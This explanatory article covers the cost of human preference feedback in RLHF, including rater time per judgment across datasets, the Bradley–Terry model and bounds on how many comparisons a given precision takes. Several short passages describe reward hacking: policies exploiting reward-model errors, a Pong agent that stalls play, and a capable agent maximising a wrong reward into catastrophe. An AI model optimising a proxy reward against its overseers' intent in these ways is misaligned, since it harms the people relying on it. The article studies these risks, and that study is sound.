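# The Cost of Precise Human Preference Feedback: How Rater Effort Grows with the Precision Required

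## What does precision mean for a model of human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a formula, such as whether a summary is clear or a story engaging. People called raters compare answers in pairs. From their choices, developers fit a reward model, which scores any answer, and then train the AI system to produce answers that score well. The reward model's scores replace raters' judgments during this training because it needs far more judgments than people could give. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and raters saw less than 1% of it.

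A reward model approximates what raters want, and more human work should make the approximation better. The amount of extra work needed depends on how "better" is defined.

### From a rater's choice to a trained system

A model of human preferences is trained on comparisons, also called labels, each of which records one judgment of which of two answers is better. Christiano and colleagues showed raters two video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Raters could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. Judging language takes more effort. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked raters to read a conversation and two replies, place their preference on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justify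 it in a sentence or two. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that some developers collect graded preferences like these and then reduce them to a plain A or B before fitting a model.

Raters can also rank several answers at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked raters to rank between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, but comparisons from the same ranking are not independent evidence. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each ranking together.

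To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out from a statistician's point of view. Each answer has a true score, or reward, that nobody observes directly, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

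P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the true scores, and their difference is the reward gap. If the gap is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so a rater picks the better answer about 73% of the time. This rises to 95% with a gap of 3 and falls to 52.5%, barely better than chance, with a gap of 0.1.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the gap from recorded choices. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the gap that makes this result most likely is ln(73/27), or 0.99. With ten raters, a 7 to 3 split gives a gap of 0.85 and an 8 to 2 split gives 1.39, so one person's choice moves the estimate by about half a point. Developers seldom collect that many opinions on one pair. They pool choices over many different answers and adjust the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

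Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, since adding 5 to every score changes none of the probabilities, as Liu and colleagues point out. The formula also makes the generous assumption that a rater almost never errs when the gap is very large. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. That lowers the 73% in the example to about 71% and caps the chance of a correct answer at 95%, however large the gap.

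What remains is to train the policy, which is the AI system seen as a rule for producing answers. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. Left alone, this process can carry the policy towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and maximise

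average reward − τ × KL(policy, starting policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from where it began, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Some researchers instead fix a maximum divergence, called a KL budget.

The raters may not be finished at this point. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the beginning of training in one experiment, the resulting Pong player sometimes avoided losing points but never scored, so the same volley went on indefinitely. They concluded that people have to keep judging while the policy changes.

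### What rater effort consists of

Rater effort is the total human time spent labeling, training raters, and checking their work. Labeling time is the number of labels times the minutes each one takes.

The time needed per label varies widely. Christiano's raters took three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips. In the dataset of Wang and colleagues, the average conversation is 2,638 characters long and the average reply 1,695, so a rater comparing two replies reads about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand English words, before choosing. These raters could also search the web to check facts, and they had to write a justification.

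Additional labels can come from rating new pairs or from having more people rate the same pairs. Wang and colleagues required three to five independent judgments of every pair, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded the pair if those three lay more than two steps apart on the scale. Each comparison that reached the reward model therefore took the work of at least three people, and some judgments were never used. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) considers a similar choice in testing AI systems, where a fixed number of judgments can be divided among many items with few raters each or fewer items with more raters each. When the analysis accounts for how individual raters behave from item to item, reliable tests need more raters per item. As a hypothetical example, collecting three judgments on each of 10,000 pairs, at five minutes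 a judgment, would take 2,500 hours.

Training and checking the raters takes additional time. Ouyang and colleagues chose raters with a screening test, onboarded them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Raters for *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier dataset in the same series as Wang and colleagues', took a course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses, and at least two people then reviewed every annotation. If each review takes half as long as the original judgment, two reviews double the human time. Lambert describes a typical contract with a labelling company as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The early weeks are spent largely on calibration, and buyers can expect to discard a larger share of those batches than of later ones.

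Training effort grows with the number of raters, while reviewing effort grows with the number of labels. Most papers report the number of comparisons, which doesn't account for either.

### Five measures of precision

Precision is how close the learned preferences come to the true ones. Researchers measure it in at least five ways.

1. Error in the score: the distance between the learned reward gap and the true gap. Example: the true gap is 1, the model puts it at 1.3, and the error is 0.3.
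2. Pair accuracy: the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. Example: it orders 80 pairs out of 100 correctly.
3. Reliability of an item's score: the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences between items and not rating noise, from 0 to 1. Example: scores vary across a set of answers with a variance of 10, of which 2 is noise, so reliability is 0.8.
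4. True quality of the policy: how good the trained system's answers are by the true reward, whatever the reward model makes of them. Example: the average true reward of its answers rises from 0 to 0.6.
5. Safety under hard optimisation: whether outcomes stay acceptable when a very capable system does all it can to maximise the learned reward. Example: a coding agent that runs a power grid maximises its learned reward, and the lights stay on.

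A model can do well on pair accuracy and badly on score error, or the reverse. If the true score gap between two answers is 1, a model that estimates it as 0.01 orders the pair correctly, but its estimate is off by 0.99. If the true gap is 0.1 and the model estimates −0.1, the error is only 0.2, but the order is wrong.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as agreement with the order of the true rewards, which nobody can observe outside a simulation. Developers can check agreement with raters' labels, but raters err, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of raters who had supplied training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of a held-out group with 69.6%. If raters share the same preferences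 and differ only by independent chance, agreement of 72.6% puts the ceiling for any model between 73% (if every pair is either obvious or an exact tie) and 84% (if all pairs are equally hard). A score of 72.4% could therefore be within a point of the ceiling or more than ten points below it.

Reliability is a property of the ratings of particular items, not of the reward model, and it matters most where developers use averaged ratings directly, such as to decide which of two systems is better. Reported reliability can depend on whether it was measured before or after the data were filtered. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, a related measure of agreement between raters on which 1 is perfect, of 0.890. They credit this partly to careful recruitment and partly to filtering out outlying judgments and pairs with large disagreements. Because the figure describes the finished dataset,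 agreement among the raw judgments was presumably lower.

Most developers care more about the final policy than about the reward model, and a more accurate reward model does not necessarily train a better policy. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow. If it ranks every answer correctly but gives the likely answers nearly equal scores, the training algorithm has almost no gradient to follow. Wang and colleagues compared a reward model trained on multilingual data with one trained on English data. The multilingual model was more accurate on RM-Bench, a standard test of pair accuracy, by 82.4% to 79.9%. But on Arena Hard, a test of answer quality where the starting policy scored 62.4, the policy trained against the multilingual model reached only 69.8, while the one trained against the English model reached 87.0. The English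 model was the more accurate of the two on another test, JudgeBench, so these results don't cleanly refute accuracy as a measure, but they do mean that an accuracy figure depends on the pairs used to measure it.

Measuring a policy's true quality requires knowing the true reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) therefore simulate the rater with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and define its scores as the true reward. This model labels the comparisons, and smaller reward models learn from the labels. The researchers then use the large model to measure the true improvement in the answers the smaller models choose, for a given number of comparisons and a given KL budget. These measurements are exact, but they apply to a simulated rater rather than a person.

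None of the measures taken on the pairs that raters compared guarantees a good policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can have low error on its training data and still produce a policy with large regret, meaning that the policy performs far worse than the best achievable one. This happens mainly because optimisation moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the data.

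*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines the extreme case of that worry, safety under hard optimisation. It sets the threshold for catastrophe between the values of two outcomes. In the first, a robot running on an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a highly competent robot maximises an arbitrary reward, unrelated to anyone's wishes, and may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Any outcome with a value below the threshold is catastrophic. Precision is then the number of bits of information that the learned reward carries about the true one. A set of comparisons must contain at least that many bits, and a plain choice between A and B supplies at most one. The agent in this model knows its environment and maximises without error, so the model describes a far more capable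 system than the ones in the experiments above.

Rater effort grows at a different rate for each of these five measures, so a claim about how many more labels "twice the precision" requires is meaningful only if we know which measure it refers to.

### The claim that precision is expensive

The claim is that methods designed to use fewer labels still need a great deal of human work, and that this work grows with the precision required.

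The early results look like evidence against the first part, but they leave open how much feedback a stricter standard of precision would require. Christiano and colleagues set out to be "economical with user feedback", and taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour of human time. They argued that further savings in labels had already reached diminishing returns, because an Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage. But anyone can judge a backflip in a few seconds, and the only test of precision was whether the robot landed upright and did it again.

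Either part can also hold without the other. A project might need thousands of hours at any level of precision because recruiting and training raters takes up most of them. Another might need few hours at first and become impractical only when somebody asks for the last few points of accuracy.

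## How much human work have preference datasets taken?

In 2017, a few hours of human judgment were enough to train a simulated robot to walk or a program to win Atari games. A large preference dataset for a language model now probably takes thousands of hours, because developers collect more labels and each label takes longer.

### A few hours in 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each task already had a scoring rule, which the researchers hid from the system during training and used afterwards to measure the result. Precision here therefore means the true quality of the policy. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences, then compared pairs of short clips. A robotics task took 700 comparisons, or 35 to 58 minutes of work at three to five seconds each. An Atari game took 5,500 comparisons, and the longest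 experiments used about five hours of human time.

With 700 labels, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. There, 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as 3,300 error-free labels computed from the true score. The researchers suggest that the shortfall came from mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and the contractors' uneven pace. In the game Qbert, the system trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

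Christiano and colleagues claimed to have cut human interaction roughly a thousandfold compared with having a person score everything the system does. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work, in which people compared whole runs instead of short clips, but used less than ten times as much human time.

Raters needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short clip. For longer clips, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. Longer clips were more useful for training the reward model per comparison but less useful per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which rating time grew proportionally.

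*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* argued on financial grounds that further savings in labels had reached diminishing returns. An Atari experiment cost $61, of which $36 was for labour, so halving the number of labels would have saved $18, and no method of reducing them could have saved more than $36.

Robotics researchers still work at about this scale. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people each compared 50 pairs of videos of a simulated robot pressing a button and 50 of it opening a door, which gave 500 labels per task. The tasks differ from those of 2017, so the drop from 700 to 500 doesn't measure progress. If these raters were as quick as Christiano's, each task still took well under an hour of human time.

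### How long one judgment takes

Pictures are also quick to compare. In a small survey reported in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 10.7 seconds per item to compare paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate them directly. The 15 experts who compared paintings for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) were slower, with median times of 21 to 28 seconds per pair, and they could not submit an answer in the first ten seconds. Their comparisons took 108 hours in total.

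Music can't be skimmed in the same way. Raters for *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) listened to each clip for 22.8 seconds on average, or about 46 seconds per two-clip comparison. The median was 13.5 seconds per clip, so a minority of long sessions pulled the average up. The 4,027 comparisons took about 51 hours of listening in total.

For text, the best measurements come from *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), in which 21 people judged 100 items for helpfulness and 21 judged 100 for harmlessness. A judgment took 56 to 57 seconds on average. *PERSONAJUDGE* excluded idle pauses longer than 30 seconds, which may also have removed some quiet reading, so the true figure could be higher. The raters then explained their reasoning aloud, which added 275 seconds per item for helpfulness and 309 for harmlessness, making the total time per item about six times as long.

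Raters need even longer to compare long documents. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), raters compared pairs of research reports written by AI systems. The guidelines encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and the researchers flagged and resampled any pair that a rater finished in under three minutes. At least three people judged every pair, so a majority vote of three took 30 to 45 minutes of human time if the raters followed the guidelines. These figures come from the instructions, not from measured times, and raters paid by the task have a reason to hurry.

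Some AI outputs, such as websites, have to be used before people can judge them. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected 6,858 votes from people who had asked two AI systems to build the same website and then tried both results. The researchers kept a vote only if the person had spent between one and ten minutes with the websites. This filter only limits the time per vote, so the total could be anywhere from 114 to 1,143 hours, all from users who came to have a website built.

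No single experiment had the same raters compare all these kinds of material, and the projects differ in pay, instructions and how they measured time. But comparing two research reports took 120 to 300 times as long as comparing two robot clips, and that gap is too large for those differences to explain.

### More people, reading more

As of 2026, the largest recent human preference datasets released for training models are those in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, according to Lambert. The first, *HelpSteer*, contains 37,120 responses rated one at a time by about 200 people. At least two other people reviewed every rating, which added at least 74,000 reviews.

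The most recent preference dataset, by Wang and colleagues, contains 40,476 pairs. With three judgments kept for each pair, it has 121,428 judgments. If every pair had received the maximum of five, raters would have made 202,380 judgments on these pairs, plus those on discarded pairs.

Raters also have more to read. They read about 3,700 characters per pair on average in HelpSteer2-Preference, the previous dataset in the series, compared with about 6,000 in the new one and about 7,500 for its programming tasks. The new dataset also has more than four times as many pairs, so reading all of it once means reading about seven times as much text. More than half of the pairs went to specialists, who had a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software for code, or fluency in the language concerned.

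Reading a thousand words takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace. If making a choice and justifying it in one or two sentences takes another minute, the judgments took roughly 10,100 to 16,900 hours. This estimate leaves out fact-checking. It also leaves out most of the writing, because the project's guidelines asked raters to score each reply on five qualities and explain its helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. Not all of that work was for the preference label, but the same people did it in the same sitting.

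More than 6,400 people took part, so the average rater judged about 19 to 32 of the pairs in the final dataset. When each rater judges so few pairs, training becomes a large share of the effort. The entrance test for *HelpSteer* had 35 responses, about as many as 17 pairs contain. If every rater in the newer project had taken a test of that length, it would have added 55% to 90% to the judging time.

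Other projects have spread similar amounts of work over far fewer people. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset of 41,844 judgments from 227 people. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two people with a graduate degree in the subject and two ordinary crowdworkers. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a study of how people want public spaces to look, collected 42,235 image comparisons from 18 participants over five two-week batches, or about 2,350 each. The small group left the organisers with fewer people to train, but they learned the tastes of only those 18. They found that asking about six criteria at once tired the participants, and cut the number to three per pair.

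Developers also have to repeat the work. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the answers come from the current family of models, so labels lose value as the model changes. He mentions 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They asked people to verify a small part of them and used language models and reward models to sort the rest.

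The human part began with a seed set of 80,000 pairs and continued through eight rounds. Language models first wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good answer should contain, and how to judge it. A rater then decided which answer was better. For factual questions, raters had to use a search engine, and for code, they had a language model run the program. They could consult language models on other questions too, but the final judgment had to be their own. After each round, the researchers trained a reward model, checked it against the verified pairs, and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong.

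Fewer than 20 people did this work over about nine months. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. Machines alone then filtered the remaining tens of millions, and the final training set had 26 million pairs.

If the raters verified 500,000 pairs, the largest possible number, the work would have taken about 1,400 hours at 10 seconds a pair, or about 41,700 hours at 5 minutes a pair. The higher figure is impossible for this team, since 20 people working 40 hours a week for 39 weeks work only 31,200 hours. The real number of pairs may have been much smaller. Liu, Zeng and colleagues put the team's output at 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, or about 78,000 to 117,000 over nine months, which would take between 220 and 9,750 hours at the same speeds. Perhaps 500,000 is well above the real number, or the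 weekly figure leaves out some of the work.

The times are also for relatively easy pairs. The team sped up the work by prioritizing objective questions with little controversy, having language models check many of the answers in advance, and discarding pairs when the rater couldn't decide. Several of the researchers labelled pairs without pay, so the dollar figures understate the cost. The total also excludes the hours people spent making the human labels that some of the public datasets already contained.

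The researchers measured precision as pair accuracy, averaged over several standard tests, and by that measure the human checking helped a lot. When they added 12 million unchecked pairs to the seed set, the reward model did no better than with the seed set alone. Language models had produced many of the labels in these public datasets, so the result doesn't show that 12 million careful human labels would be useless. But we can learn little about a dataset from its number of labels unless we know how much work went into each one.

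A smaller experiment tested how much the extra work per label helped. The same raters checked three comparable batches of pairs, each in a different way, and the researchers added each batch to the seed data. The seed data alone gave a score of 71.0.

- Raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points.
- Raters who also saw the notes written by language models raised it by 1.1 points.
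- Raters who followed the full procedure, with search engines and language models to consult, raised it by 3.2 points.

Before any checking, the three batches' scores differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. Raters who look things up presumably work more slowly, but here their judgments were far more useful than the quick ones.

### The figures side by side

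Totals marked "est." are the number of judgments multiplied by the time per judgment. A dash means only that the table has no figure.

| Work | What raters judged | Judgments | Raters | Time per judgment | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robotics | Two clips of 1–2 seconds | 700 per task | – | 3–5 seconds | 35–58 minutes per task (est.) |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Two clips of 1–2 seconds | 5,500 per game | – | 3–5 seconds | Up to about 5 hours per game |
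| *HelpSteer* | One response at a time | 37,120 | About 200 | – | – |
| *ResponseRank* (MultiPref) | Two answers | 41,844 | 227 | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | A conversation and two replies | 121,428 or more | Over 6,400 | About 5 minutes (assumed) | 10,100–16,900 hours (est.) |
| Liu, Zeng and colleagues | Two answers, with fact-checking | Under 500,000 pairs | Under 20 | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | Under 31,200 hours (est.) |
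| *PAWS* | Two robot videos | 500 per task | 10 | – | – |
| *The urban right to AI* | Two images, on up to three criteria | 42,235 | 18 | – | – |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | Two paintings | – | 15 experts | 21–28 seconds (median) | 108 hours |
| *CMI-RewardBench* | Two pieces of music | 4,027 | – | 46 seconds of listening | 51 hours (est.) |
| *PERSONAJUDGE* | Conversations | 4,200 | 21 per set | 56–57 seconds | 66 hours, or 407 with spoken reasons (est.) |
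| *Interaction-as-a-Judge* | Two working websites | 6,858 | Volunteer users | 1–10 minutes (filter) | 114–1,143 hours (est.) |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Two research reports | – | 16 | 10–15 minutes (instructed) | – |

### Is it still not worth saving labels?

At the US minimum wage, Christiano's contractors cost about 0.7 cents per label. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report 10 to 70 cents, which is 14 to 97 times as much. Having people verify all 26 million pairs in the final training set would have taken at least 72,000 hours and, at those prices, cost $2.6 million to $18 million.

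Developers' behaviour is better evidence than higher prices that saving labels still pays, because the 2017 argument compared labour with computing, and computing bills have grown too. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use machine feedback or ready-made reward models, because collecting preferences is so expensive and hard to organise. A contract for about $500,000 counts as a small one. If saving labels no longer paid, these teams would have little reason to avoid buying them.

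The 2017 view still fits tasks that anyone can judge in a few seconds, such as the robot videos in *PAWS*. It fit language models poorly, because judging their output can require minutes of reading, a search engine and a degree in the subject. Lambert also thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model.

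## How many comparisons does a smaller error require?

Halving the error in an estimated reward gap takes four times as many comparisons, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. This inverse-square rule follows from the randomness of individual choices, so it applies even when all raters are careful and want the same thing. Putting two answers in the right order can take far fewer comparisons than measuring the gap between them. Other goals take more comparisons than measuring the gap, especially when rewards vary over a wide range.

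### The inverse-square rule

Suppose many raters independently compare the same two answers, and each picks the better one with the probability p that the Bradley–Terry model gives for the gap between the answers. Their choices behave like tosses of a biased coin. After n choices, the observed share for the better answer typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error.

To turn this into an error in the gap, divide it by the slope of the curve that connects gaps to probabilities. Under Bradley–Terry that slope is also p(1 − p), so

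standard error of the gap = 1 / √(n × p(1 − p))

The quantity p(1 − p) is the Fisher information of one comparison, a standard measure of how much information an observation gives about an unknown number. It is highest, at 1/4, when raters split evenly. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the standard error of any unbiased estimate from n comparisons is therefore at least 2/√n. An error of 0.1 takes at least 400 comparisons, and an error of 0.01 takes at least 40,000. At one minute per comparison, about the speed of the raters in *PERSONAJUDGE*, a single pair of answers would need about 7 hours of work for an error of 0.1 and 667 hours for an error of 0.01.

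In the earlier example, 73 of 100 raters preferred A, which gives an estimated gap of 0.99. The standard error of that estimate is 0.23, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.44.

The number of judgments also depends on the size of the gap, and on whether the aim is to measure it or only to learn which answer is better:

| True gap | Raters who pick the better answer | Judgments to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.1 | Judgments for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time |
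|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 401 | About 1,080 |
| 1 | 73% | 509 | 11 |
| 3 | 95% | 2,210 | 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 million | 1 |

With a gap of 3, a single rater nearly always gets the order right. Measuring the gap takes more than 2,000 raters, because nearly all of them give the same answer and each further judgment adds little information. When two items are nearly tied, the size of the gap is relatively easy to estimate, but it is hard to tell which item people prefer.

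### Telling a preference from a tie

Developers often want to know whether people prefer one of two answers. The usual statistical standard allows a 5% chance of reporting a preference when the answers are tied and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real preference. The number of judgments needed is then roughly 2/(p − ½)², where p is the true probability that a judgment favors a given answer.

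| True split | Reward gap | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75/25 | 1.10 | 29 |
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 190 |
| 55/45 | 0.20 | 780 |
| 51/49 | 0.04 | 19,600 |

Going from a 60/40 preference to 51/49 makes the advantage ten times smaller and requires a hundred times as many comparisons. At a minute per judgment, the number in the last row would take 327 hours for one pair. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the purpose. If the goal is a policy that gives good answers, choosing the worse answer in this pair loses only 0.04 of reward. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) suggest designing the questions so that raters don't have to compare nearly identical options.

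Information theory gives another way to count the cost of noise. If a rater gives the right answer a fraction q of the time and the mistakes fall at random, the limit of one bit per choice drops to

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

For q = 0.75 this limit is 0.19 bit, so it takes at least five or six such labels to supply as much information as one error-free label can. That accuracy is plausible for real raters, if a little pessimistic. Freedman and colleagues note that in three well-known RLHF projects, annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. If two people are each independently right with probability q, they disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so these rates correspond to an accuracy of 76% to 87% and a limit of 0.20 to 0.44 bit per label. At 51% accuracy the limit is about 0.0003 bit, so one bit takes at least about 3,500 labels.

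These calculations assume that mistakes are independent. Mistakes that raters share do not average out, however many labels developers collect.

### Why some rating errors are useful

Rating errors are also informative, because how often they occur depends on the size of the gap between the options. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends academic conferences to a student. Papers on applications are worth 8 to her, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, averaging 6.6. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, averaging 5.6, so the system should recommend the first. If application papers were worth 6 instead, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and it should recommend the second.

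The three types of paper are in the same order in both cases, so a professor who never errs would answer every question about them the same way in both. The system would then have no basis for choosing which conference to recommend. The answers would differ between the two cases if the professor erred more often when the gap was small.

Too much noise also increases the number of comparisons required. In the example, one professor is so erratic that he picks application papers over benchmark papers only 50.75% of the time. The standard error formula implies that measuring that gap of 3 to within about one point would take 40,000 of his answers. A rater who chose correctly 92% of the time, which is close to the ideal rate for this purpose, would need to give only about 20.

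In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove that feedback can leave the best policy undetermined if raters always pick the better option. The same can happen when nobody knows how the raters' error rate depends on the gap between the options, even if only two candidate policies remain.

### From one gap to a whole reward model

A reward model pools judgments on many different pairs, so the number of comparisons it needs depends on how many unknown numbers it contains.

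Theorists usually study a linear reward model, in which a language model turns each answer into d numbers, called features, and the reward is their weighted sum. The features are fixed, and the developers estimate the d weights. Liu and colleagues list typical values of d as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B.

Each comparison gives information about only the combination of weights that determines the gap between its two answers. To learn all d weights, developers need at least d comparisons whose combinations are linearly independent, and many times more for a small error. In large samples, the average squared error in the gaps of the compared pairs is at least about 4d/n, or d times the bound for a single gap.

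With d = 4,096, reaching a typical error of 0.1 requires 1.6 million comparisons, or 27,000 hours of rater time at one minute per comparison. Reaching 0.01 requires 164 million comparisons. The 40,476 pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with one label per pair, would give a typical error of about 0.64.

Real reward models may need more or fewer comparisons than this calculation suggests. Developers usually train all of a model's weights, not just the last d, so there is more to learn. But many combinations of features hardly vary among sensible answers, so estimating them poorly has little effect on how the model scores those answers. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the features of meaningful prompts and answers usually lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

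Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any number of comparisons, when developers collect the data in advance and don't choose new questions in light of earlier answers:

typical gap error ≤ C × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

- The typical gap error is the root-mean-square error over the pairs that raters compared.
- n is the number of comparisons and d the number of weights.
- δ is the probability that the bound fails.
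- L and B are limits on the size of the feature list and of the weight list, so no reward can exceed LB.
- γ is 1/(2 + e^LB + e^−LB), which is the Fisher information p(1 − p) of a comparison with a gap of LB.
- λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. It can be zero if the comparisons cover every combination of weights.
- C is a constant that the proof does not specify.

With λ at zero, an error of ε requires a number of comparisons proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²ε²). Because the constant C is unknown, the formula shows how the requirement grows but not the actual number of comparisons. When d is large, reducing the probability of failure, δ, barely increases the requirement. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% raises log(1/δ) from about 3 to 7, which is negligible beside a d of 4,096.

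Zhu and colleagues show that a small error on the compared pairs can still produce a bad policy, even in a problem with only four possible answers. In their example, a policy that always picks the answer with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, no matter how many comparisons are used to estimate the scores. An answer that raters have seldom compared can get a high estimated score by luck, and the policy will then pick it.

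Their remedy is pessimism. The developers keep every set of weights reasonably compatible with the data, rather than only the best estimate. They judge each policy by the lowest value any of these sets gives it, and choose the policy whose lowest value is highest. The loss in the four-answer problem then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In general, the loss also depends on a coverage coefficient, Λ, which is large when the compared answers have little in common with the best ones.

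Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any method of turning such data into a policy, there is a problem on which the loss is at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). Reaching a loss of ε therefore takes on the order of Λ²d/ε² comparisons in the worst case, whatever the algorithm.

Many systems take a series of actions, and raters compare whole runs. Wang, Liu and Jin put an interface between the raters and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. When the algorithm needs the reward for a run, the interface looks at all the reward functions that still fit the raters' earlier answers. If those functions nearly agree about the run, it returns their value without asking anyone. If they disagree, raters compare the run with a fixed reference run many times, and the share of wins yields an estimate of the reward. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of questions is at most proportional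 to

d² / (α² × g(ε)²)

Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures how many times a learner can mispredict the reward before it has learned the reward function. For a linear model, d is roughly the number of weights. α is the smallest slope of the curve that maps gaps to choice probabilities, and plays the same role as γ. g(ε) is the largest error in the rewards at which the learning algorithm still finds a policy within ε of the best. In simple problems, g(ε) is proportional to ε/H, where H is the number of steps in a run.

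One factor of d comes from the number of runs that need human judgment. The other factor of d and the 1/ε² come from comparing each run repeatedly. A version that builds the raters' answers directly into the learning algorithm reduces the dependence on d but leaves the 1/ε² unchanged.

The number of questions does not depend on how much experience the algorithm needs to learn. If the interface's candidate functions include the true reward, a system can train for ten times as long without needing ten times as much rating. This helps limit rater effort, because training runs are usually what grows.

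### When rewards vary widely

The constants γ and α can make these bounds very large, since both shrink exponentially as the range of rewards grows. In the bound of Zhu and colleagues, the factor 1/γ² is 26 when LB is 1, 22,600 when it is 5, and 485 million when it is 10. Some of this is because the proof is conservative. The factor in the large-sample theory is only 1/γ, which still grows exponentially but is 22,000 when LB is 10.

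People nearly always prefer both good and excellent answers to a bad one, so it takes many comparisons with a bad answer to tell good from excellent. Suppose two answers beat a poor reference answer by gaps of 5 and 6. Raters prefer them to the reference 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. Detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance and 80% power takes about 8,000 comparisons with the reference. If raters compare the two answers directly, they prefer the better one 73% of the time, and about 34 comparisons are enough.

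Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use this observation to remove the exponential. Earlier work had conjectured that it might be unavoidable. Their algorithm trains a policy in stages, and at each stage raters compare its new answers with those of a fixed opponent:

1. The first opponent is the starting policy.
2. The algorithm trains a new policy to win against the opponent, with a bonus that encourages it to try answers that might win.
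3. The new policy becomes the opponent for the next stage.

Even against a weak opponent, a stage yields a policy that is better by a fixed amount of reward. After about as many stages as the width of the reward range, the opponent is good enough that the remaining gaps are small and the comparisons informative. The number of comparisons needed for a policy within ε of the best is, apart from logarithmic factors, proportional to

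d × R⁷ × log(N/δ) / ε²

where R is the range of rewards, N the number of reward functions under consideration and d the number of features in a linear model of the choice probabilities. The guarantee requires fresh labels throughout training, and the true reward must be among the N functions.

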